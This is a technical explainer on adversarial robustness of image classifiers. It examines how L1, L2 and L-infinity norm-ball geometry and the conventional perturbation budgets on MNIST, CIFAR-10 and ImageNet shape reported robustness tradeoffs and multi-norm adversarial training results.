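# How the geometry of norm balls and the choice of budgets shape robustness across L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations

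## Norm balls, budgets and where the usual numbers come from

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the usual example, someone adds a faint pattern to a photograph. A person still sees the same picture, but a neural network that had recognised the object now names a different one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first pointing out the effect, and define a network's robustness by how easy it is to find such an image close to the original.

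Researchers mostly use the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms to measure how close two inputs are. A model made robust to small changes in one norm often remains vulnerable to small changes in another, and many papers report a tradeoff between robustness in different norms. The size of that tradeoff depends on the budgets, which are the largest changes the experimenters allow in each norm. The usual budgets have less justification than their wide use suggests.

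### Three ways to measure a change

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, called coordinates, one for each colour value of each pixel. MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, has d = 784 (28 by 28 pixels). CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has d = 3,072 (32 by 32 pixels, three colours). ImageNet photographs at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels have d = 150,528. All values here run from 0 to 1. Image files usually store 256 levels, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255, and a budget of 8/255 lets a coordinate move by up to eight levels, or about 0.031.

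The general Lp norm raises the absolute change of every coordinate to the power p, adds the results, and takes the p-th root. Take an image with four coordinates and the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0):

- L1 adds the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest single change: 0.4.

Now spread the same total of 0.7 evenly, so that each coordinate moves by 0.175. The L1 norm stays at 0.7, the L2 norm falls to 0.35 and the L-infinity norm to 0.175. Put all 0.7 on one coordinate instead and the three norms agree at 0.7. So L1 is indifferent to how a change spreads over the image, while L-infinity is very lenient toward changes that touch everything a little. L2 sits between them. (Some papers also use L0, which simply counts the changed pixels.)

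None of these norms is a model of human vision. Carlini and Wagner used L0, L2 and L-infinity because earlier work had used them, and wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity. If a norm did track perception, researchers could find the size at which a change becomes visible and set every budget there.

### Balls, attacks and training

The budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a given norm, and the norm ball is the set of all perturbations within that budget. In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc, the L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the L1 ball is a square rotated 45 degrees so that its corners lie on the axes. In d dimensions, the L-infinity ball is a cube with 2^d corners, and at each corner every coordinate changes by the full budget. The corners of the L1 ball still lie on the axes, where only one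 coordinate changes, by the full budget.

An attack is a search procedure for harmful perturbations. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack found within the budget. Images that the model gets wrong without any perturbation also count as failures. Because an attack can miss harmful perturbations, measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no perturbation within some radius changes the model's answer on a given image. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget, and a published benchmark figure is normally one point on it.

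Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, score robustness to several norms in two ways. One score is the error averaged over the perturbation types. The other is the error against an adversary who picks the most effective type for each image. The second score gives union accuracy, the share of images on which the model withstands the attacks in every norm considered. Suppose that out of ten images a model withstands L-infinity attacks on images 1 to 6, L2 attacks on 1 to 7 and L1 attacks on 4 to 10. Its robust accuracies are 60%, 70% and 70%, which average 67%, but it withstands all three attacks only on images 4, 5 and 6, so its union accuracy is 30%. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, so a budget that makes one norm much harder than the others can largely determine it.

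The main defense is adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed inputs found by attacking it as it learns. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation in the ball that raises the model's loss (its measure of error) the most, and the outer problem is to adjust the model's weights to make that worst loss small. They searched for the perturbation with projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the ball, moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss, puts the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. For each training image, they took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

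An attack's best step depends on the norm. For L-infinity, it moves all coordinates by the same amount, and for L2 it follows the gradient. For L1, the textbook step moves only the coordinate with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh found this so slow that they wrote an attack that moves many coordinates at a time.

Training for several norms needs a rule for combining their attacks. Tramèr and Boneh tried a "max" strategy, which runs every attack and trains on the most damaging result for each image, and an "avg" strategy, which trains on all the results. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the attacks into one search. At every step their method, multi steepest descent, tries the L-infinity, L2 and L1 moves and keeps the one that raises the loss most. All three methods use budgets in both training and testing,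 and the two sets need not match. To get a reasonable result from "avg" on MNIST, for instance, Maini and colleagues trained with an L1 radius of 12 and tested at 10.

### When one ball contains another

Whether several norms pose several problems at all depends on the budgets. For any perturbation, and any p smaller than q, two standard inequalities hold:

Lq norm ≤ Lp norm ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) × Lq norm

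The left inequality becomes an equality when only one coordinate changes, as in the example above with 0.7 on a single coordinate, and the right one does when all coordinates change by the same amount. For p = 1 and q = infinity, the exponent is 1 (counting 1/∞ as zero), so the factor is d. For L1 and L2, or L2 and L-infinity, the exponent is one half, so the factor is √d.

The inclusion rules follow directly. If εp ≤ εq, every perturbation in the Lp ball has an Lq norm of at most εp, hence at most εq, and the Lp ball lies inside the Lq ball. If εp ≥ d^(1/p − 1/q) × εq, the right-hand inequality puts the Lq ball inside the Lp ball. Between the two limits neither ball contains the other, because a one-coordinate change of size εp lies outside the Lq ball and an evenly spread change at the edge of the Lq ball lies outside the Lp ball. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all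 adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, take this middle range as the only interesting case. For the three norms it reads:

- L-infinity and L2: ε∞ < ε2 < √d × ε∞
- L2 and L1: ε2 < ε1 < √d × ε2
- L-infinity and L1: ε∞ < ε1 < d × ε∞

With four coordinates and ε∞ = 0.2, the L1 budget must be strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 for neither ball to contain the other. At ε1 = 0.5, the change (0.5, 0, 0, 0) is in the L1 ball but outside the L-infinity ball, while (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) is in the L-infinity ball but outside the L1 ball because its L1 norm is 0.8. At ε1 = 0.8, the L1 ball includes that second change and contains the entire L-infinity ball.

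If one norm ball contains another, a model whose answer doesn't change under any perturbation in the larger ball is also robust in the smaller one. True robust accuracy is therefore at least as high in the smaller ball, and the union score for the pair equals the score for the larger ball. Training for both norms reduces to training for the one with the larger ball, as Croce and Hein (2022) note in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* before setting the case aside. Measured scores can violate these relations slightly, because an attack on the smaller ball may find an adversarial example that the attack on the larger ball missed. Such discrepancies come from weakness in the larger-ball attack, not from the geometry.

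Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no pixel can change by more than 1, whatever the L1 budget. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so a perturbation within an L1 budget of ε1 has an L2 norm of at most √ε1. For valid images, the L1 ball therefore fits inside the L2 ball whenever √ε1 ≤ ε2, even if ε1 is larger than ε2. The usual MNIST budgets of ε1 = 10 and ε2 = 2 don't meet this condition, since √10 is about 3.2.

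The middle range is wide, and it widens with d. A change to one coordinate has the same size in every norm, however large the image is, so the lower limit does not depend on d. The upper limit grows with d because it comes from a change spread evenly over all the coordinates. If every coordinate changes by 0.01, the L-infinity norm is 0.01 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the L2 norm is 0.28, 0.55 and 3.9 respectively, and the L1 norm is 7.84, 30.72 and about 1,505. For L1 against L-infinity, the upper limit is therefore 784 times the lower one on MNIST and 150,528 times on ImageNet. An experimenter can pick any L1 budget between the two limits without making either norm redundant.

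Even in the middle range, the two balls may share few harmful perturbations. Croce and Hein tested this on normally trained models in a 2019 paper. At the radii they used, none of the harmful perturbations found by an L1 attack lay in the L-infinity ball, and none found by an L-infinity attack lay in the L1 ball. Because the attacks found perturbations in separate parts of the union, a defense against one can leave a model highly vulnerable to the other.

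### Why no exchange rate between norms follows from geometry

The norms alone do not provide a natural rate for converting an L-infinity budget, such as 8/255, into an L1 budget. A linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, shows why.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the L-infinity case for a linear model. The most harmful perturbation moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights have average magnitude m and the input has d dimensions, the shift is ε × m × d. It grows with the dimension even though the perturbation's L-infinity norm does not, and this was their explanation for adversarial examples: many tiny changes add up to a large one. The sum of the absolute weights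 is their L1 norm, and L1 is called the dual norm of L-infinity. L2 is its own dual, so an L2 perturbation can shift the output by up to ε2 times the L2 norm of the weights. The dual of L1 is L-infinity, so the most harmful L1 perturbation puts all of ε1 on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight and shifts the output by ε1 times the L-infinity norm of the weights.

If all of a classifier's weights have the same size, the three budgets do equal damage when ε1 = √d × ε2 = d × ε∞, the upper limit of the inclusion rules. If the classifier uses only one coordinate, they do equal damage when ε1 = ε2 = ε∞, the lower limit. Real networks fall between these extremes, at a point that depends on the data, the architecture and the training. Geometry alone is therefore not enough for calibration, which means choosing budgets in different norms that are comparable by a stated rule. Calibration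 must also draw on human perception, the behaviour of models, or a decision about which threats matter.

### L-infinity budgets: from one grey level to 8/255

The first L-infinity budgets came with arguments. Goodfellow and colleagues based theirs on the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to a change that moves every coordinate by less than that. Their ImageNet demonstration therefore used ε = 0.007, which they describe as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after their network's conversion to real numbers. On the 0-to-1 scale, the smallest bit is 1/255, or about 0.004.

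On MNIST they used a much larger budget, 0.25, and gave a different reason in a footnote. They argued that MNIST pixels are nearly binary, each roughly encoding "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should handle perturbations "within a range of width 0.5", and that people can read the altered digits without trouble. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 without giving a reason. Those images had been preprocessed to have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the value does not carry over to raw pixels.

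A budget of one grey level is meant to keep the change invisible, while a budget of 0.25 allows a change that anyone can see, as long as the right answer stays the same. Requiring only that the answer stay the same permits far larger budgets on MNIST, where strokes are black on white or the reverse, than on photographs with fine shading. Later papers rarely state which standard they use.

Mądry and colleagues used budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and both became conventions. Their main text gives no reason for either value. They write only that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity between images, and they leave better notions of similarity to future research. The earlier arguments do not justify these values. A budget of 0.3 spans a range of width 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 in the MNIST footnote, and 8/255 is eight times the precision of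 the data.

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the upper limit for a meaningful L-infinity budget is 0.5. Above that, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could get right. This argument was raised against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports retraining the MNIST model at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and training did not succeed above 0.3. The paper calls this understandable because the distortion is clearly perceptible at such sizes, but that explanation seems inadequate. At 0.4, a black pixel can rise to at most 0.4 and a white one can fall no lower than 0.6, so rounding each pixel to the nearer end would restore a purely black-and-white digit. Failure at 0.4 therefore looks more like a limit of the training method than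 of the task. Still, 0.3 was about the largest budget at which the standard recipe worked, which gives the number a meaning it did not have before.

The origin of the ImageNet value, 4/255, is even less well documented. Croce and Hein simply call it standard in their 2022 paper. It is half the CIFAR-10 value. Tramèr and Boneh had earlier used 4/255 on CIFAR-10, also without giving a reason in the main text.

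### L2 and L1 budgets

Early L2 work mostly didn't set a budget. Szegedy and colleagues, and then Carlini and Wagner, looked for the smallest perturbation that fools the model and reported its size. A fixed budget becomes necessary when the result is the percentage of images the model still classifies correctly under attack.

For MNIST, Maini and colleagues report that an earlier multi-norm defense by Schott and colleagues used budgets of 1.5 in L2, 0.3 in L-infinity and 12 changed pixels in L0. Tramèr and Boneh chose budgets of 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, and Maini and colleagues kept both. Neither of these two papers explains the numbers in its main text.

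For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh set no L2 budget and used an L1 budget of 2000/255, about 7.8. Maini and colleagues trained what they describe as the first CIFAR-10 model robust to all three norms at once, with budgets of 0.03 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. Their L-infinity budget is slightly easier than 8/255, which is 0.0314. They do not explain the 0.5 or the 12 in their main text. Two years later, Croce and Hein called 12 "commonly used" and referred to 0.5 as the usual L2 radius. As far as these papers show, both numbers became standard through repeated use.

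The L1 budgets are easy to interpret because each coordinate can move by at most 1, so a budget of 12 covers any change to twelve coordinates. Maini and colleagues note that an L1 adversary is therefore strictly stronger than an L0 adversary with the same radius, and they chose to defend against the L1 adversary for that reason. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 12 equals the L0 budget that Schott and colleagues used on MNIST, which may not be a coincidence, but they don't draw this link themselves. The budgets are round numbers on whichever scale the researchers had in mind: 8, 4 and 2000 in grey levels, and 0.3, 0.5, 10 and 12 on the 0-to-1 scale.

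ImageNet is the only case where an L2 budget comes with an explicit argument. Croce and Hein (2022) chose ε2 = 2 for two reasons. Robust accuracy at that size was "still in a reasonable range of 40%", and 2 is almost exactly the L2 radius that their geometric result gives for ε∞ = 4/255 and ε1 = 255. The first reason depends on what existing models can withstand, so weaker models would have led to a different budget, and stronger ones might too. The second depends on ε1 = 255, which they chose themselves and don't defend separately. The L2 model they started from was trained at a radius of 3, so here too the training and test budgets differ.

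The current reference values still include that 3 but not the 255. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) list the budgets used with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the public leaderboard RobustBench. For L-infinity, L2 and L1 respectively, the budgets are 4/255, 3 and 40 on ImageNet, and 8/255, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. They present these values as standard and do not derive them there. Elsewhere they object to scoring models "at a single, arbitrary" budget. They also say that available benchmarks do not cover robustness to sparse perturbations, among which they count L1. The L1 budgets of 12 and 40 are therefore reference values for running AutoAttack, not settings from an established L1 ranking.

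The table lists the budgets. A dash means the source sets no budget in that norm. The last column covers only the main text. The ratio ε1/ε∞ is the number of coordinates that can change by the full L-infinity budget before the L1 budget runs out.

| Dataset | Source | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Ratio ε1/ε∞ | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.25 | – | – | – | Pixels nearly binary, digits still legible |
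| MNIST | Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | – | – | – | None |
| MNIST | Tramèr and Boneh | 0.3 | 2 | 10 | 33 | None |
| MNIST | Maini and colleagues | 0.3 | 2 | 10 | 33 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | – | – | – | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Tramèr and Boneh | 4/255 | – | 2000/255 | 500 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Maini and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 | 400 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Croce and Hein, 2022 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 383 | Common use |
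| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack reference values in Scionis and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 383 | Standard values |
| ImageNet | Goodfellow and colleagues | One grey level (1/255) | – | – | – | Precision of 8-bit images |
| ImageNet | Croce and Hein, 2022 | 4/255 | 2 | 255 | 16,256 | For L2 only: 40% robust accuracy, and fit with the other two |
| ImageNet | AutoAttack reference values in Scionis and colleagues | 4/255 | 3 | 40 | 2,550 | Standard values |

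Every row with two or more budgets falls in the middle range, so no ball contains another in the same row. On MNIST, for example, an L1 budget of 10 lies between 0.3 and 784 × 0.3, which is 235. But the rows differ in where they fall within that range. The L1 budget divided by the L-infinity budget is about 4% of the number of coordinates on MNIST, 12% to 16% on CIFAR-10, and either 11% or under 2% on ImageNet, depending on whether the L1 budget is 255 or 40. Relative to the L-infinity attack in the same row, an L1 attack is therefore much weaker with the standard ImageNet values than with those of Croce and Hein, and the stated reasons give no basis for preferring either set.

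## CIFAR-10 at the standard budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and the standard budgets are 8/255 (about 0.0314) in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. An attacker who spreads the budget evenly over the image can change every colour value by eight grey levels in L-infinity, by 0.5/√3,072 (0.009, or 2.3 levels) in L2, and by 12/3,072 (almost exactly one level) in L1.

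If the attacker concentrates the change instead, the order reverses. The L-infinity budget still limits each colour value to a change of eight levels. The L2 budget allows a single value to change by half its range. The L1 budget allows twelve values to change from one end of the range to the other, which is enough to turn four black pixels white.

The same extremes show how far each ball reaches beyond the others:

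- A corner of the L-infinity ball has an L2 norm of √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74 and an L1 norm of 3,072 × 8/255 = 96.4. That is more than three times the L2 budget and eight times the L1 budget.
- An L2 perturbation on one coordinate has an L-infinity norm of 0.5, sixteen times the L-infinity budget. Spread evenly, an L2 perturbation has an L1 norm of √3,072 × 0.5 = 27.7, more than twice the L1 budget.
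- Twelve full changes have an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of √12 = 3.46, so they lie far outside both other balls.

### Random points and worst points

The balls do overlap, and by volume the overlap is very lopsided. Take a random point of the L-infinity ball. Each coordinate is a uniform draw between −8/255 and 8/255, and the square of such a draw averages a third of (8/255)². Adding up 3,072 of these squares and taking the root gives an L2 norm of

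√(3,072/3) × 8/255 = 32 × 8/255 ≈ 1.00

The L2 norm of a random point in the L-infinity ball varies little because it depends on a sum of so many independent terms. Its standard deviation is about 0.008, so the L2 budget of 0.5 is about 60 standard deviations below the typical value. Almost none of the L-infinity ball therefore lies in the L2 ball, and the entire L2 ball has less than one part in 10^690 of the L-infinity ball's volume. The L1 ball also contains almost none of the L-infinity ball, since a random point of the L-infinity ball has an L1 norm of about 48, four times the budget.

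Going the other way, the overlap is large. The coordinates of a random point of the L2 ball behave almost like 3,072 independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5/√3,072, or 0.0090. The L-infinity budget is 3.48 of these standard deviations. A single draw exceeds it with a probability of about 0.0005, so the chance that none of the 3,072 draws does is about (1 − 0.0005)^3,072, or 0.21. Roughly a fifth of the L2 ball's volume therefore lies in the L-infinity ball. A similar calculation for the L1 ball gives a little over a third. (These figures ignore the limits on pixel values.)

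L-infinity robustness does not solve a fifth of the L2 problem, because an attacker does not sample the ball at random. Close to an image, a network's loss is roughly linear, so each coordinate's change contributes in proportion to the gradient there, and the contributions add up. Random changes have random signs, so most of their contributions cancel, whereas an attacker chooses every sign so that each contribution raises the loss. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) call this alignment the mark of adversarial noise.

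Chosen perturbations are far more harmful than random ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that in high dimensions, the distance a random point in an L2 ball reaches along one fixed direction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ε/√d. At a budget of 0.5, only one random point in a million gets further than 0.043 in the harmful direction, while the worst point gets the full 0.5. In the L-infinity ball, if all gradient entries have the same size, the worst corner raises the loss by 96 times the standard deviation of a random point's effect.

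A linear function reaches its maximum over a ball at an extreme point, such as a corner of the L-infinity ball. Two balls can therefore share most of their volume but almost none of their harmful perturbations. In a 2019 test by Croce and Hein, for example, L1 and L-infinity attacks produced entirely separate perturbations. By the calculation above, about 98% of the L1 ball's volume lies in the L-infinity ball at their small CIFAR-10 budgets of 2/255, 0.1 and 2. For the L2 ball the share is about 96%, but only 16% of the perturbations from their L2 attack lay in the L-infinity ball.

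### The linear case

A linear classifier makes it possible to say exactly when robustness in one norm helps in another. Its answer depends on the sign of its output, and the size of that output is the margin. An attack succeeds when it shifts the output by more than the margin, and the largest possible shift is the budget times the dual norm of the weights. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer therefore has size

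distance to the boundary = margin / dual norm of the weights

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives this by growing a ball around the image until it touches the decision boundary. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) restates a known result that, among linear classifiers that separate the training data with a fixed minimum margin, the most robust one in a given norm has the smallest dual norm. For L-infinity, the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights, and minimising it usually leaves many weights at zero, whereas for L1 it is the largest absolute weight, and minimising it spreads the weight over many coordinates.

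The table lists the largest shift that each attack can cause at the standard budgets for two extreme classifiers, both with weights that add up to 1. One gives all 3,072 coordinates the same weight, and the other uses a single coordinate.

| Weights | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| One coordinate | 0.031 | 0.5 | 1 |

(The last entry would be 12 if a colour value could move by more than 1.)

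If a classifier's weights are evenly spread across the coordinates, robustness to L-infinity implies robustness to L2 and L1, because the L-infinity attack is by far the strongest. If the classifier uses only one coordinate, robustness to L1 implies robustness to L2 and L-infinity. These implications hold even though no ball contains another, because they depend on the classifier as well as on the balls.

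Between the extremes, suppose k coordinates have weight 1/k each and the rest have none. The L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks then produce shifts of 0.0314, 0.5/√k and 12/k. The L1 attack is the strongest when k is below the ratio ε1/ε∞, about 383, and the L-infinity attack is the strongest when k is above it. The L2 attack is never the strongest because the L2 ball lies inside the convex hull of the L1 and L-infinity balls.

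The L-infinity attack causes the same shift in both rows of the table, so an L-infinity budget gives no reason to prefer spread weights to concentrated ones. If the margin is 0.1, both classifiers pass the L-infinity test comfortably. The classifier with evenly spread weights would also withstand an L1 perturbation of 300, but changing one colour value by just over 0.1 defeats the other.

L1 and L-infinity robustness compete only when the data force a choice between them. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 and all others are 0.51 in images of class A, while the first is 0 and all others are 0.49 in class B. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a margin of 0.5. It easily survives the L-infinity attack but fails against the L1 attack, which can change that coordinate from 1 to 0. A classifier that averages the other 3,071 coordinates has a margin of 0.01. It survives the L1 attack,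 which shifts the average by at most 0.004, but fails against the L-infinity attack, which can shift it by 0.031.

A better classifier would not help, because the image with 0 in the first coordinate and 0.51 everywhere else can be reached from class A by an L1 change of 1 and from class B by an L-infinity change of 0.02. A classifier robust in both norms would have to give it two different labels. Tramèr and Boneh proved a tradeoff of this kind for a simple artificial distribution.

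The conflict in the example disappears if the L-infinity budget is 4/255. An L-infinity attack can then raise class B's faint coordinates only from 0.49 to about 0.506. Closing the remaining gap to 0.51 in all 3,071 coordinates would take an L1 change of more than 13, which exceeds the budget of 12. So even though the conflict in the example is mathematically certain, it depends on the particular data and budgets.

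*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that if the average images of two classes lie close together in L2 distance, any linear classifier with a low error rate has low robustness, even within a single norm.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that a linear classifier's robustness curves in any two norms are identical once the budget axis is rescaled by the ratio of the two dual norms. Each linear classifier therefore has an exact conversion factor between budgets in different norms, but the factor varies from one classifier to the next. The paper also constructs two linear classifiers whose L2 curves cross while their L-infinity curves do not, so which one is more robust can depend on the norm and the budget.

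The linear argument carries over approximately to networks if the gradient of the loss replaces the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that a small attack raises the loss by the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, and that training on a mix of clean and slightly perturbed images amounts to penalizing that dual norm. L-infinity training therefore reduces the sum of the absolute gradient entries, while L1 training reduces the largest one. Both results are exact only for very small budgets, although the paper's experiments suggest that the linear term dominates at commonly used budgets. The gradient also changes from image to image, so a single network can be like the evenly spread classifier on some images and closer to the one-coordinate classifier on others.

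### Three geometric rules for setting budgets

If the exchange rate depends on the classifier, a rule that uses only geometry leaves out the classifier's effect. Three simple rules compute the L1 and L2 budgets from the L-infinity budget, and at 8/255 they give very different answers.

| Rule | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Which ball contains which |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal radii | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | L-infinity contains L2, L2 contains L1 |
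| Standard budgets | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 | None |
| Equal volume | 0.031 | 0.84 | 35.5 | None |
| Equal average change | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | L1 contains L2, L2 contains L-infinity |

**Equal radii** are convenient in proofs. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) compares L-infinity and L2 at the same ε, in a setting where the best L2-robust classifier uses one coordinate. The two attacks are equally harmful to such a classifier because each can move that coordinate by at most ε. The paper's L2 result therefore carries over directly to L-infinity. Equal radii are of little use for images. An L1 budget of 0.031 would let an attacker change one colour value by eight grey levels, which should usually not change even an undefended network's prediction.

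**Equal average change** sets ε_p = ε∞ × d^(1/p), so that a perturbation that changes every coordinate by ε∞ exactly uses up each budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose it because the Lp norm grows as d^(1/p) for a given typical change per pixel. They add that the rule keeps the average ratio of image size to perturbation size constant across norms and image resolutions, so the budgets could match a fixed threshold of human perception. The rule also helped them correct a prediction by Goodfellow and colleagues that vulnerability would grow in proportion to the number of coordinates. Networks normally start training with weights that scale as 1/√d, so vulnerability grows only as √d.

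The perception argument works for perturbations that cover the whole image but fails for concentrated ones. An L1 budget of 96.4 lets an attacker change 32 pixels, about 3% of the picture, from black to white. This change has an L2 norm of 9.8, more than five times that of an L-infinity corner, and most people would see it at once. The rule also makes the L1 ball contain the other two, so L1 robustness is the only problem left to solve.

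**Equal volume** sits between the two. The volumes of the balls are (2ε∞)^d for L-infinity, π^(d/2) × ε2^d / Γ(d/2 + 1) for L2 and (2ε1)^d / d! for L1, where Γ is the function that extends the factorial. Setting them equal and taking the d-th root gives, for large d,

ε2 ≈ √(2d/(πe)) × ε∞ and ε1 ≈ (d/e) × ε∞

where e is 2.718. The exact values for d = 3,072 are 0.84 and 35.5.

Published experiments seem to have applied this rule inconsistently. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses the simpler formula ε2 = √(d/π) × ε∞ and says that it overestimates by a constant factor, which works out at 17%. At 8/255, the formula gives 0.98 with d = 3,072. The paper's own CIFAR value is an L2 budget of 36/255 for an L-infinity budget of 2/255. That fits d = 1,024, the number of pixels, while using all 3,072 colour values would give 62.5/255. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) uses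 the same formula and reports ε2 = 0.4905 on CIFAR-10, which fits 4/255 and d = 3,072. The two papers' conversions therefore seem to differ by a factor of √3.

The standard budgets give the L-infinity attacker the largest ball by volume. An L2 ball of radius 0.5 has the same volume as an L-infinity ball of radius 4.7/255, and an L1 ball of radius 12 matches an L-infinity ball of radius 2.7/255.

It's not clear why volume should matter, though. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) proves that if an L2 ball and an L-infinity ball have the same volume, the fraction of it they share shrinks to zero as the dimension grows. Direct calculation gives an overlap of about one part in 10^80 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. The paper uses this to explain why a defense in one norm doesn't protect against the other. But the theorem is about random points, while attacks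 find extreme ones, and two balls can have entirely different extreme points even when they share most of their volume.

A different approach is to set budgets by the measured effect of attacks instead of by geometry. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓ_p Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) object that researchers often choose attack budgets arbitrarily and justify them by looking at a few examples. For every model, dataset and norm, they choose the budget to aim for an accuracy under attack of one third of the model's normal test accuracy. This makes attacks comparable across norms, which they need to study the shape of perturbations. It would not work for ranking defenses, because a more robust model would receive a larger budget.

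### What training in one norm does for the others

The linear case suggests that L-infinity training and L1 training should leave different weaknesses. Croce and Hein's 2022 paper has the cleanest test of this at the standard budgets. They trained a mid-sized network, a PreAct ResNet-18, from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs (passes through the training data). They used the same three budgets for training and testing, and ten attack steps per batch of images during training. They kept the most robust version from each run and averaged the results over three runs. They measured robust accuracy with two versions of APGD, an automatically tuned form of projected gradient descent that is part of AutoAttack.

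They compared training in one norm with five ways of training for several norms: "max", "avg", multi steepest descent, SAT and their own method, E-AT. SAT picks one of the three norms at random for each batch, and E-AT uses only L1 and L-infinity attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Average | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 38.0 | 84.0 |
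| L2 only | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 | 40.5 | 88.9 |
| L1 only | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 | 48.8 | 85.9 |
| "Max" (worst of three) | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 53.4 | 80.4 |
| Multi steepest descent | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 53.4 | 81.1 |
| E-AT | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 54.2 | 81.9 |
| SAT | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 83.9 |
| "Avg" | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 53.8 | 84.6 |

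An undefended network of the same type scores 94.4% on clean images and 0.0% against each of the three attacks, so all the robustness in the table comes from training.

L2 robustness seems to be almost a by-product of training on L1 or L-infinity attacks. L1 training reaches 64.9% L2 robust accuracy and L-infinity training 59.7%, against 68.7% for a network trained on L2 attacks. Containment explains only part of this, because the L2 balls inside the L1 and L-infinity balls are much smaller than the L2 budget. The L1 ball contains an L2 ball of radius 12/√3,072, or 0.22, less than half the budget, and the L-infinity ball contains one of radius 0.031, a sixteenth of the budget. The rest must come from how these networks behave, or from the combined effect of limiting small and large gradient entries.

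In the opposite direction, L2 training helps partially. It gives 27.3% robust accuracy in L-infinity and 25.3% in L1, roughly half of what specialised training achieves in each.

L-infinity training gives almost no robustness to L1 attacks. The 6.3% is about a tenth of the L1 specialist's 59.5%, and of the six single-norm transfers in the table, this one helps least. L1 training helps more against L-infinity attacks, giving 22.1%. To a first approximation, an L1 attack at 12 does more damage than an L-infinity attack at 8/255 if the largest gradient entry, in absolute value, is more than 1/383 of the sum of all absolute entries. The L-infinity-trained network is much weaker against L1 than against L-infinity, which suggests that its gradients exceed this threshold on many images. The L1-trained network is weaker against L-infinity, and its gradients seem to be spread more evenly, as expected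 from the two penalties. Measuring the gradients directly would give better evidence, since 8/255 and 12 may be too large for the linear approximation.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues wrote that, in their experiments, training with one norm also protected against attacks in others. Croce and Hein's L2 column is consistent with this, but their L1 result for the L-infinity-trained network is not.

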